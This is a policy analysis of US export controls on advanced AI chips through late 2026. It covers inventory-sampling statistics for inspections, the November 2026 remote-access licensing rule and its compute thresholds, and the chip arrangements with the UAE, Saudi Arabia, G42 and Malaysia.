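When BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and, as Morrison Foerster noted, a licence exception for companies that develop, make or store advanced chips. The exception carries a small audit duty. Under the January 2025 text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, companies that use the exception must be able to account for the chips entering and leaving each facility and must update those records at least every six months. An auditor could use the records to find the warehouse where a consignment disappeared, but they would not help once the chips had reached a data centre.

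The status of the data centre authorisation is less certain. BIS described its November rule as undoing the AI Diffusion Rule's regulatory changes, which would suggest a return to the October 2024 terms. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter article, says in one place that the change removed the scheme's caps and in another that it removed the whole data centre framework. If the whole framework is gone, operators can no longer use the 2024 terms, which are then only a model for future agreements. Anyone planning to rely on those terms should first check section 748.15 of the EAR as amended in November.

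### How many chips to check

Once in the machine hall, inspectors would draw a random sample from the shipment list and ask to see those chips, because reading all 35,000 serial numbers in the hypothetical shipment would take weeks.

If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, each draw has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that all 300 draws do so is about 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

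chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 1 − 0.05 = 95%

If only 0.1 per cent are missing, the same 300 checks will probably find nothing:

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 1 − 0.74 = 26%

The inspectors would need roughly 2,900 checks to get back to 95 per cent. Dividing 3 by the missing share approximates the number of checks needed, giving 300 if 1 per cent of the chips are missing and 3,000 if 0.1 per cent are. The true figure for 0.1 per cent is a little lower because the inspectors never draw the same chip twice.

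| Chips missing out of 35,000 | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 2,900 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 (1%) | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 200 (about 0.6%) | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 35 (0.1%) | 26% | 64% | 95% |

At five minutes a chip, 300 checks would take one person 25 hours, and 2,900 would take about six working weeks. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how small a diversion the supplier government wants to detect. If 758 H200s had left the building, roughly the number at which the remote access rule begins to apply, about 140 checks would give a 95 per cent chance of noticing. A few hundred checks are therefore enough to detect a large diversion, but they would often miss the loss of four or five servers.

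The calculation holds only if the inspectors pick the sample. If the operator picks it, 300 successful checks show only that the operator has 300 chips. The inspectors should also keep the selected numbers secret until they arrive, or the operator could bring back just those chips.

The 95 per cent figure also assumes that nobody can fake a serial number. A printed label is easy to copy, and a number on a screen comes from the operator's own computer. A more secure method would use a secret key built into the processor. The inspector would supply a random number, the chip would sign it, and the inspector would check the signature against the manufacturer's records. Without a check like this, 95 per cent is the chance of catching an operator that has lost chips but not tried to disguise the loss.

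Drawing 300 serial numbers from across the whole list is a more dependable check than opening 38 eight-processor servers and reading all 304 chips inside, though it requires much more walking. Checking whole servers works well if someone has taken single chips from many machines. But if the missing 1 per cent of chips went as complete servers, about 44 of the 4,375 servers are missing, and a sample of 38 has only a 32 per cent chance of including one of them.

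A chip that isn't in its rack may be a spare or under repair rather than missing. With the stock figures from the earlier example, a sample of 300 would on average include about eight spares, two or three chips under repair and one or two that nobody could account for. To tell these apart, the inspectors would have to look in the storeroom and confirm the repairs with the manufacturer.

### Who is using the chips

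If inspectors find all 35,000 chips, they know that the operator has kept its hardware, but not who is using it. The operator could rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese military laboratory without moving any of them, and inspectors would still find all 35,000. Nor would a count reveal a commercial customer whose use needs a licence under the November 2026 rule.

To investigate how the chips are used, inspectors need the operator's routine records. Contracts and identity checks show who the customer claims to be. Access logs show which accounts connected, when, and from which network addresses, though a customer can disguise its location by connecting through another country. The scheduling software, which assigns work to the chips, records how many each account used and for how long.

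These records allow a second kind of stocktaking, in hours of use. Suppose that 33,600 chips are installed. In a 30-day month they can supply about 24.2 million chip-hours (33,600 × 720). The operator's books might account for them like this:

available = billed to customers + operator's own work + idle or under maintenance + unexplained

24.19 million = 19.50 million + 2.40 million + 1.57 million + 0.72 million

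The unexplained 720,000 chip-hours equal 1,000 chips running all month, enough to exceed the remote access threshold. The operator could hide this use by recording the chips as idle. But an H200 can draw up to 700 watts, so running 1,000 of them at full load could raise the site's power consumption by as much as 700 kilowatts, and the electricity company keeps its own records. On a site this size, the discrepancy would be only about 3 per cent of the processors' maximum power draw, so it might be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

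The 2024 terms would have given inspectors some of what they need. Operators had to submit a plan for logging and monitoring, describe how much computing power each intended use required, and report on actual use every six months. If a customer that had planned to run a small translation service was occupying 4,000 processors, BIS would have good reason to ask why. The rule did not require operators to send BIS the logs. BIS's right to review records on site covered the certifications and the information in the reports, so an operator could argue that it did not cover the detailed logs. A supplier government that wants the logs should name them in the terms and say how long the operator must keep them.

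The purpose of the work is even harder to determine. Thousands of chips working together for several weeks suggest that a customer is training a large model, while demand that rises and falls with office hours suggests that people are using a finished one. Neither pattern shows whether the model is meant for drug research or weapons design. To find out, inspectors would have to see the customer's data or code, which most customers would refuse to show them. The data centre's operator may be unable to see it either, because some processors, including the H200, can keep a customer's work encrypted even from the operator. Cloud companies sell this as a security feature.

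## How are re-export, resale and remote use restricted?

Inspectors can learn only a limited amount about what a data centre's customers are doing, so the supplier government also restricts who may own or rent the chips. The American rules on moving and reselling chips are old and fairly settled. The rules on renting them date mostly from 19 November 2026, and lawyers already dispute parts of them.

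### Duties that stay with the chip

A chip that is subject to the EAR remains so after the first sale. If an Emirati company sends an H200 to Kazakhstan, that is a re-export, and it needs whatever licence the United States requires for that destination, recipient and use. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. Selling the chip to another company in the UAE is an in-country transfer, but a company can also make one without selling or moving the chip. An operator that bought servers for weather forecasting and later uses them for missile design has made a transfer and needs a licence for it.

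These duties also fall on later holders. Suppose a Gulf operator goes bankrupt and its liquidator sells the servers to a dealer. If the dealer ships them to Shanghai without a licence, it breaks American law just as the operator would have, even though it has never dealt with BIS. The conditions on the original licence are less likely to bind later holders. If the licence required quarterly reports from the operator, the dealer would probably owe none, because nobody had passed that condition on to it. An exporter can ask its buyer to impose the same terms on the next buyer by contract, but the exporter may never learn of a second sale.

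The EAR also forbid anyone to buy, finance, store, service or use a controlled item they know was unlawfully exported or transferred. A repair company or a bank can therefore break the rules even if it had no part in the shipment.

Recipient governments sometimes add their own controls. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export or transship advanced American AI chips. Malaysian customs officers can stop a shipment at the port, which American officials cannot do. But the permit applies only to chips leaving the country, so it does not restrict customers abroad from remotely using chips in Malaysia.

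### Chips inside foreign-made equipment

The EAR's *de minimis* rule limits when a reseller can escape American law by building the chips into something else. A foreign-made product generally falls outside the regulations if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 per cent of its value. The limit is 10 per cent for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea.

American share = value of controlled American parts ÷ value of the finished product

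A hypothetical European company puts eight American processors, at $30,000 each, into a $400,000 server. The American share is 60 per cent ($240,000 ÷ $400,000), so the server is still subject to the EAR. If the company installs that server in a prefabricated data centre module worth $1.2 million, with its own cooling and power supply, the share falls to 20 per cent and, on the percentage alone, the module would not be subject to the EAR.

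The November 2026 rule blocks this route for data centres that serve restricted companies on a large scale. According to Morrison Foerster, the control applies to the American items inside a finished product, and a re-exporter that knows of the prohibited use cannot rely on the *de minimis* rule. BIS can also control processors from Taiwan under the foreign direct product rules, which have no percentage test and can cover a foreign-made server as well as the chips in it.

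### The gap that cloud rental opened

Re-export rules apply only when a chip goes to someone. A company in Shenzhen that rents computing time in Malaysia receives only data, so BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 left the rental outside the EAR. BIS took a similar view of software. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, explains that BIS saw no export when foreigners used a program on an American server, as long as they could not download it.

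Before November 2026, a data centre could generally rent chips to a company that would have needed a licence to buy them. Apart from any conditions on the hardware, the main limit was a May 2025 warning from BIS that exporters might need a licence if they knew a cloud provider would train models for Chinese military or weapons purposes. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial customers.

The commercial trade was large enough that well-known companies took part. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. For training a model, renting chips is nearly as good as owning them, because the customer can download the finished weights and keep them after the contract ends. But the customer depends on an operator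 that can cut off its access, which from the US government's point of view is better than having the same chips in Shenzhen.

### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese parents

Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country in Group D:5. Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under an American arms embargo, and it includes China. The requirement applies wherever the recipient is located, so sending even one H200 to a Chinese company's Singapore office requires a licence.

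The AI Diffusion Rule created doubt about this requirement. In January 2025 it moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a new section of the EAR, as part of a worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that it did. According to CM Trade Law, the promise of non-enforcement covered only destination-based requirements, and only for sales that did not involve companies with a parent from China or another D:5 country.

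An exporter that sold to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary without a licence in December 2025, for example, would have broken the rules as BIS reads them. CM Trade Law advises exporters to trace each customer's ultimate owners and consider whether past sales call for a voluntary disclosure to BIS.

The guidance also left Chinese companies, in summer 2026, with a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore, although they could rent the same chips in Singapore without a licence. The Federal Register notice of January 2026 had opened case-by-case review for H200-class chips going to China, but kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers elsewhere.

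### How the November 2026 rule reaches remote use

BIS published its interim final rule on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. The text runs to 132 pages, and BIS issued it without prior notice and comment under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. (The text speaks of "Super Intelligence" or "SI" chips where earlier rules said AI, because of an executive order on terminology.)

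The new section 744.24 of the EAR does not declare cloud rental to be an export. It requires a licence for the chips when all of the following are true:

- Someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country an advanced AI chip, a computer containing one, or related software or technology. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is outside this control.
- The chips are for a data centre that will give "direct or indirect access" to its computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country.
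- The access exceeds a combined TPP of 12 million.
- The person sending or transferring the chips has "knowledge" of this at the time.

The restrictions in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) text apply to foreign data centres "wherever located", so a Norwegian data centre with a large Chinese customer is included. Johnson describes them more narrowly, as covering data centres in embargoed countries. BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption for or against approval.

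Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. Suppose a server maker sells 2,000 H200s to an operator in Johor whose website is in Chinese, whose largest investor is in Beijing, and which refuses to name its main customer. The server maker has no proof of a prohibited use, but it would have trouble arguing that it did not know. If the operator had instead shown it convincing forged contracts with Japanese customers, the server maker would have a good defence.

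The rule also covers data centres that change their customers. An operator might import chips for European customers and lease them to a Chinese company two years later. Although the chips haven't moved, BIS treats the change in end use as an in-country transfer. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies whether or not the current holder took part in the original export. The same principle bound the dealer in the bankruptcy example. It lets BIS regulate much of the rental business without overturning its 2009 and 2014 opinions.

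The rule therefore seems to leave out data centres in the United States. If an American company buys chips from an American supplier, installs them in Virginia and rents them to a Chinese company, nobody has exported or re-exported the chips, or transferred them within a foreign country, so on a plain reading section 744.24 does not apply.

BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. BIS reasoned that these do not pose the same national security threat. However, the same chips can run a recommender system and later train a language model. If a customer encrypted its work, the operator would have to rely mostly on the customer's word about which one it was running.

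### Counting to 12 million

For the H200, with a TPP of 15,832, the threshold falls between 757 and 758 chips:

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips reach it sooner. Nvidia lists 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for a server with eight B200 chips, assuming the chips skip zeros. Halving that figure removes the assumption, and dividing by the eight chips gives 4,500 trillion per chip, or a TPP of 36,000 (4,500 × 8). The B300, a later version, is especially fast with 4-bit numbers, at about 15,000 trillion operations per second without skipping zeros. BIS uses a chip's highest score at any precision, so the B300's TPP is 60,000 (15,000 × 4).

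| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold | Combined TPP | With one more chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 11,984,824 | 12,000,656 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 11,988,000 | 12,024,000 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 12,000,000 | 12,060,000 |

The rule applies above 12 million, so 200 B300s, or exactly 25 eight-processor servers, are still within the threshold.

With that much computing power, a customer could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H200. The same work would take about 3,700 hours on 757 H200s. Such a model is now well behind the best ones, and leading companies use far larger clusters. The threshold is therefore better suited to slowing the training of new leading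 models than to preventing Chinese developers from using American chips at all.

TPP is also a rate, so the threshold limits how much computing power a customer can access at one time, not how long they can use it. A company could use 757 H200s continuously for a year, or about 6.6 million chip-hours, and stay within the threshold, while one that used 800 for an afternoon would exceed it.

BIS anticipated that an operator might split a large customer's chips between buildings, so the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator runs 400 H200s in Johor and 400 in Batam, across the strait in Indonesia, as one system for a Chinese customer, the operator needs a licence because the total is 800. The customer could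 instead rent 400 from each of two unconnected operators without either exceeding the threshold, though training one model across both sets of chips would be awkward.

BIS is less clear about how to count several customers. In one place it refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" with a D:5 parent, and in another to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H200s at the same site, an operator might read the rule as setting a separate limit for each, while BIS might add them together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the aggregation method among the main points companies should consider commenting on. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest.

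For comparison, one exception in the AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters send each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,699 H200s. However, the old exception counted chips delivered, while the new threshold counts chips that restricted companies can use.

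### Services that were already running

Many operators had large Chinese customers before the rule appeared. Under section 744.24(b)(3), those above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, that is, by 17 February 2027, to continue. As the rule is worded, applying by then is not enough. BIS can take 90 days or more to decide an application, so an operator that applied on the first day could still reach the deadline without an answer.

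The 90-day period applies to existing services. Johnson reported that companies with pending chip sales also have 90 days, but Morrison Foerster describes a separate, conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way.

Morrison Foerster says BIS also made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave restricted companies remote access. An operator could argue that it relied on BIS's published opinions and on BIS's May 2026 statement to bona fide operators. It could also argue that the EAR control exports, re-exports and transfers, and that continuing to serve the same customer with the same chips is none of these.

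BIS could reply that some of these contracts were never cloud rental. If a Chinese company has whole servers reserved for it around the clock and the operator supplies only electricity and cooling, the company closely resembles the hardware's end user. A sale to such an end user has needed a licence since 2023. BIS's argument seems stronger for reserved servers, and the operators' for ordinary rental, where changing customers share the machines. The reported Alibaba arrangement in Johor might count as either, depending on who controlled the machines.

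If an earlier deployment was unlawful, anyone who knowingly repairs, finances or buys the chips may be breaking the rules, as well as the operator. An operator would also struggle to test in court whether the deployment was unlawful, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency's rules. BIS may have threatened operators that miss the deadline with export restrictions rather than fines because it can restrict future exports whether or not the earlier ones were lawful.

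### Licences for five more countries

The November rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, in any quantity and for any customer. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

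Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded, provided that the shipments are reported. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says that the American companies file the reports monthly. Morrison Foerster says that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file them, which may be the American company itself if it is a cloud provider shipping its own servers. The exclusion gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, since a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence and might not get one.

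But it does not release an American company from section 744.24. The requirements apply side by side. These hypothetical cases show how for H200s shipped after 19 November 2026, assuming that no other restriction applies, such as the ban on military use.

| Case | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian operator imports 100 chips for local customers | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
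| An American cloud company sends 5,000 chips to its Malaysian site for European customers | No, but the shipment must appear in a report | US headquarters |
| The same company plans to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese company | Yes | Section 744.24 |
| A Chinese company's Japanese subsidiary buys 10 chips | Yes | Chinese parent |
| A Japanese operator imports chips and rents 500 to a Chinese company | No | Below the threshold, and Japan is not one of the five |
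| The Japanese operator later increases that to 1,000 | Yes | Change of use |

Whether a deal needs permission still depends heavily on its form, as the fourth and fifth cases show. A Chinese company needs permission to own ten chips in Japan but can rent 500 there without it.

### Malaysia's response

Mustaffa (2026) reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that the new restrictions threaten projects that depend on Chinese demand.

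AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports the government's first response, on 18 November, when the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centre operators should comply. He said that Malaysia would ask the United States to clarify the rules on licensing and on services to third parties, and would then inform all 117 approved data centre projects. On the accusation behind the rule, that tenants of Malaysian data centres had re-exported chips unlawfully, he said that Malaysia had yet to receive evidence, and he wanted names and shipping manifests before acting: "We cannot simply accuse." Malaysia was already investigating the local unit of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies evading the controls. Tan reported that by 24 November the government was preparing an advisory for operators after American action against entities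 in Malaysia.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not similar restrictions on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said he had told President Trump this in Manila, and he cited Google's $15 billion project as a reason to keep American investors.

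Anwar was speaking mainly about chips that companies make in Malaysia. He accepted that American companies there could export their chips only to the United States, but insisted that Chinese companies must remain free to invest and to produce for their own markets. His statement suggests that Malaysia would resist a government assurance that required it to turn away Chinese data centre customers, though it does not reject the November rule, which concerns chips going into Malaysian data centres. The United States does not need Malaysia's agreement to refuse to license chips for those customers, but it would find it harder to learn about them without Malaysia's help.

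Most of what is known about Singapore's position predates the November rule. In early 2025 its government said that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, but that it had no legal obligation to enforce controls that another country had imposed alone. This matters for remote use because the United States imposed the November rule alone, and Singapore's customs law is of little help when no goods cross the border.

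### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would amend the 2018 Act to let the Commerce Department control remote access to an item, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require a licence without first finding a shipment or a change of use. It could also regulate a Chinese company's use of chips in Virginia, and it would have a stronger legal basis for regulating services that began before November 2026.

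The House has passed the bill, but it also needs the Senate's approval and the President's signature to become law. The November rule still ties its licence requirements to the movement or transfer of chips, which suggests that BIS did not yet have the new power when it wrote the rule. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

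## What terms did the United States set for the UAE and Saudi Arabia?

The restrictions on resale and remote use apply to buyers everywhere, but since 2024 the United States has also negotiated special terms for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which both want to become centres of AI computing. American officials have published some detail about what they allowed, but very little about what they asked for in return.

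### Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. American lawmakers had been questioning G42's dealings with China. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), the company had cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023.

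Microsoft and G42 put their security promises in a contract they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. They consulted both governments on the wording, but neither government was a party. The companies said the agreement was binding and covered trade controls, security and the responsible use of AI, but they announced it without publishing the text.

Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that if G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. Microsoft would then not have to depend on UAE courts. The UAE and most other countries have agreed by treaty to enforce foreign arbitration awards, so Microsoft could pursue G42's assets in many countries.

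But only Microsoft could bring such a case, because the US government cannot claim under a contract it did not sign. As a shareholder and supplier of G42, Microsoft has commercial reasons to settle a dispute quietly. But it also needs BIS's approval for its own shipments to the Gulf, which is probably the stronger reason for it to take a breach seriously.

### The May 2025 frameworks

The United States and the UAE agreed a framework on AI during President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, the same week that the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes the framework's centrepiece as a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the start of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that one gigawatt requires roughly 500,000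 chips.

The Commerce Department said the two governments would apply strict customer checks at the site and reserve its computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The White House said the UAE would bring its national security rules closer to American ones, guard against diversion, and pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, 100,000 for G42 and the rest for American companies. Neither government announced those figures.

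The public statements did not mention inspections. David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, argued that checking would be simple because AI servers come in large, heavy racks that a visitor could count. A large theft would indeed be hard to hide. Nvidia's GB300 systems, which the United States later approved for the Gulf, hold 72 processors per rack, so 35,000 processors would fill about 487 racks, which one person could count in a morning. But the count would not show whether all the processors were still in the racks or who was renting them.

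Just before the visit, Saudi Arabia launched Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia agreed to supply it with a first batch of 18,000 GB300s. The two governments agreed to a formal AI partnership in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman went to Washington. The White House said the partnership would give the kingdom access to American systems while protecting American technology from foreign influence. Its summary did not list the steps Saudi Arabia had promised to take.

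### The licences of autumn 2025

American companies were the first to get chips for the UAE under the new framework. In October 2025 Semafor, citing Bloomberg, reported that the United States had approved exports worth billions of dollars, but only for American companies such as Oracle. The UAE had by then agreed to invest an unspecified amount in the United States. G42 was still waiting for approval, although it had received licences for Nvidia chips under President Biden.

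Microsoft later disclosed that it had obtained licences in September for the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, to be delivered as newer GB300s. It described the safeguards behind them as updated and stringent, but did not set them out. The "equivalent" is worth a closer look, because the A100 is a chip from 2020 with a TPP of 4,992. If Microsoft converted by TPP, the licences covered about 5,000 of the latest processors:

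60,400 × 4,992 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 5,025

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. That was about a third of the yearly share that Reuters had reported for G42 in May. Based on Soliman's ratio of chips to power, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, or 7 per cent of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi.

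The limit of 35,000 is ambiguous because Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module that combines one general-purpose processor with two AI processors. If the Commerce Department was counting modules, each company could buy up to 70,000 AI processors. The phrase "Blackwell chips" suggests it was counting AI processors, in which case each company could buy up to 35,000, with a combined TPP of 2.1 billion. An inspector would need to know which count the licence uses to tell whether any were missing.

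The approvals depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department said that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance continuously. The present tense suggests that BIS and the companies were still working out some details when the approvals became public. The statement does not mention audits, inspections or any duty on the two governments. In January 2026 Soliman urged the department to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data centre operators would know what to build for.

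Publication would also help outsiders judge whether the terms were rigorous. The department might reasonably keep secret any details that would help a thief, such as how a site detects intruders, but it could safely publish how often the companies must report and whether American officials may visit.

### G42's own safeguards

G42 has said more about its precautions than the US government has. A spokesperson told Semafor in October 2025 that the company had built its security system "specifically to meet and exceed license conditions" and to provide "verifiable assurance" against diversion. G42 calls the system its Regulated Technology Environment. From Semafor's account, it works in four ways:

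- **People.** G42 screens customers, staff and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at its data centres.
- **Equipment.** G42 says that it uses only hardware from Western countries, to avoid hidden access points in Chinese equipment.
- **Separation.** The computing equipment is physically separate from systems such as cameras and cooling, so that an attacker who breaks into the cooling controls cannot get from there to the servers. It uses encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard.
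- **Monitoring.** Sensors and software record what happens inside. G42 can see changes in the use of computing power that might mean a customer is training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

The monitoring is the most valuable part for a supplier government because it records how the chips are used, which a chip count can't show. But G42 collects those records, decides what counts as suspicious and earns money from the customers it monitors. Semafor's report names no outside body that checks the records.

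Several parties could check parts of the system. Accredited laboratories test encryption products against FIPS 140-2, but not the data centres that use them. Microsoft could use its seat on G42's board and its 2024 contract. BIS promised to monitor compliance with the November 2025 approvals, and may well have seen much more than it has published. None of this is a published audit of the whole system by someone independent of G42, so "verifiable" is so far the company's own description.

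### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for many of the chips going to the UAE. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS gave the UAE's military partnership with the United States, including its support for Operation Epic Fury, as the main reason. Operation Epic Fury refers to the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

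The rule sorts recipients by name. Some also gained access to Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception for other sensitive goods, including some military items.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | Yes | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
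| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | Yes | Includes their subsidiaries |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | No | No | BIS intends to "favorably review" its applications |
| Other companies | No | No | May ask BIS to list them |

The rule sets no maximum number of chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department limited G42 to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. Eight months later G42 could import as many chips as Nvidia would sell it, at least until April 2027.

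The exemption applies only if the "ultimate consignee and all end users" are on the list. For example, G42 cannot use it to import servers for an Emirati state oil company, because state-owned companies are not covered. Cloud customers are harder to classify. A bank that rents a little computing time from G42 is probably not an end user, but a bank that reserves whole servers might be.

BIS also named the recipients but not their sites. In the list that the rule created, BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), the address column contains only the word "reserved", and a note allows delivery to any of a company's addresses in the UAE. The note mentions only STA, which G42 and Core42 may not use, so BIS seems to have drafted it in a hurry. Under the 2024 terms for data centres, an operator could move chips only between approved sites. G42 needs no such approval, so an inspector would first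 have to ask the company where its chips were.

Other companies can apply to join the list by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments can review any licence application, but the rule gives them no part in this decision. BIS will consider an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", which gives companies a reason to build systems like G42's. Morgan Lewis expects those systems to influence what American officials ask of other companies in the region.

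The treatment of MGX drew the most political criticism. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks. On inspection, though, MGX is in a stricter position than G42. Morgan Lewis notes that MGX still needs approval for each transaction, and BIS can attach reporting duties or a right to visit each time.

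### Which restrictions on use remain

Entities on the list are still subject to part 744 of the EAR, which contains the licence requirements that depend on the user or the use. G42 still needs a licence to pass chips to a company headquartered in China, even one with an office in Abu Dhabi. The November 2026 control on remote access is also in part 744, so as worded in July it applies to G42, Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary and the UAE's own ministries. If the chips are B300s, the threshold for restricted customers is 200 chips, or less than 0.6 per cent of G42's 2025 approval.

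According to the Federal Register text, BIS relaxed one restriction in part 744 by taking the UAE off the EAR's list of countries of concern for missile technology. Some limits on using American goods for missiles and drones therefore no longer apply there, but limits on using them for missiles that would carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons remain.

Since November, it has been unclear whether exports of the most powerful chips to unlisted Emirati companies need a licence. In July BIS kept the licence requirement for these companies, but for the most powerful chips it relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which it later rescinded. According to Morrison Foerster, the replacement covers Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and the five countries with a high risk of diversion. The UAE left D:4, the missile technology group, in July and is not one of the five, so the replacement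 may not cover it. But a separate clause for less powerful chips names the UAE, and BIS can hardly have meant to control those and not the stronger ones. An exporter should still check section 742.6 as amended in November before shipping to an unlisted company, and it is safest to assume that a licence is needed.

### Checking chips without a licence

BIS expected the July rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year across all kinds of goods. Each application had been a chance to question the buyer and attach conditions. The rule adds no reporting, audit or inspection duties for those who receive chips without a licence.

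It also does not preserve the conditions on earlier licences. Under Part 750, G42's "rigorous" reporting duties from November 2025 therefore probably lapsed, along with any similar duties on Microsoft or Oracle in the UAE. BIS could have prevented this by adding one sentence to keep the old conditions in force. The agency may have secured the same duties in a private agreement with G42, but it has not announced one.

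BIS still has its general powers to review exporters' records, request end-use checks and use the Unverified List. Exporters also normally file customs data that BIS could use to count the chips shipped to the UAE. BIS can remove a company from the July list without notifying the public in advance.

BIS says in the rule that it "maintains an Export Control Officer presence in the UAE" and works closely with the Emirati authorities to monitor trade. An officer who lives in the country can visit at shorter notice than a team from Washington and can get to know the customs service. But the statement appears in the background to the rule and gives the officer no right of entry. The officer's work also covers many other goods, from aircraft parts to machine tools, in a country that BIS calls a critical global logistics hub.

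The UAE's own promises also still stand, since they never depended on a licence. BIS's July announcement gives no details of the UAE's "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse" of American technology, but it says the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its own AI data centres with investment in the United States. The agreement between Microsoft and G42 presumably continues too, and may now contain G42's most detailed enforceable duties. Because it is a private contract, the US government would have to rely on Microsoft to enforce them.

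G42 needs BIS's help before April 2027, so it has a practical reason to keep reporting even if the law no longer requires it.

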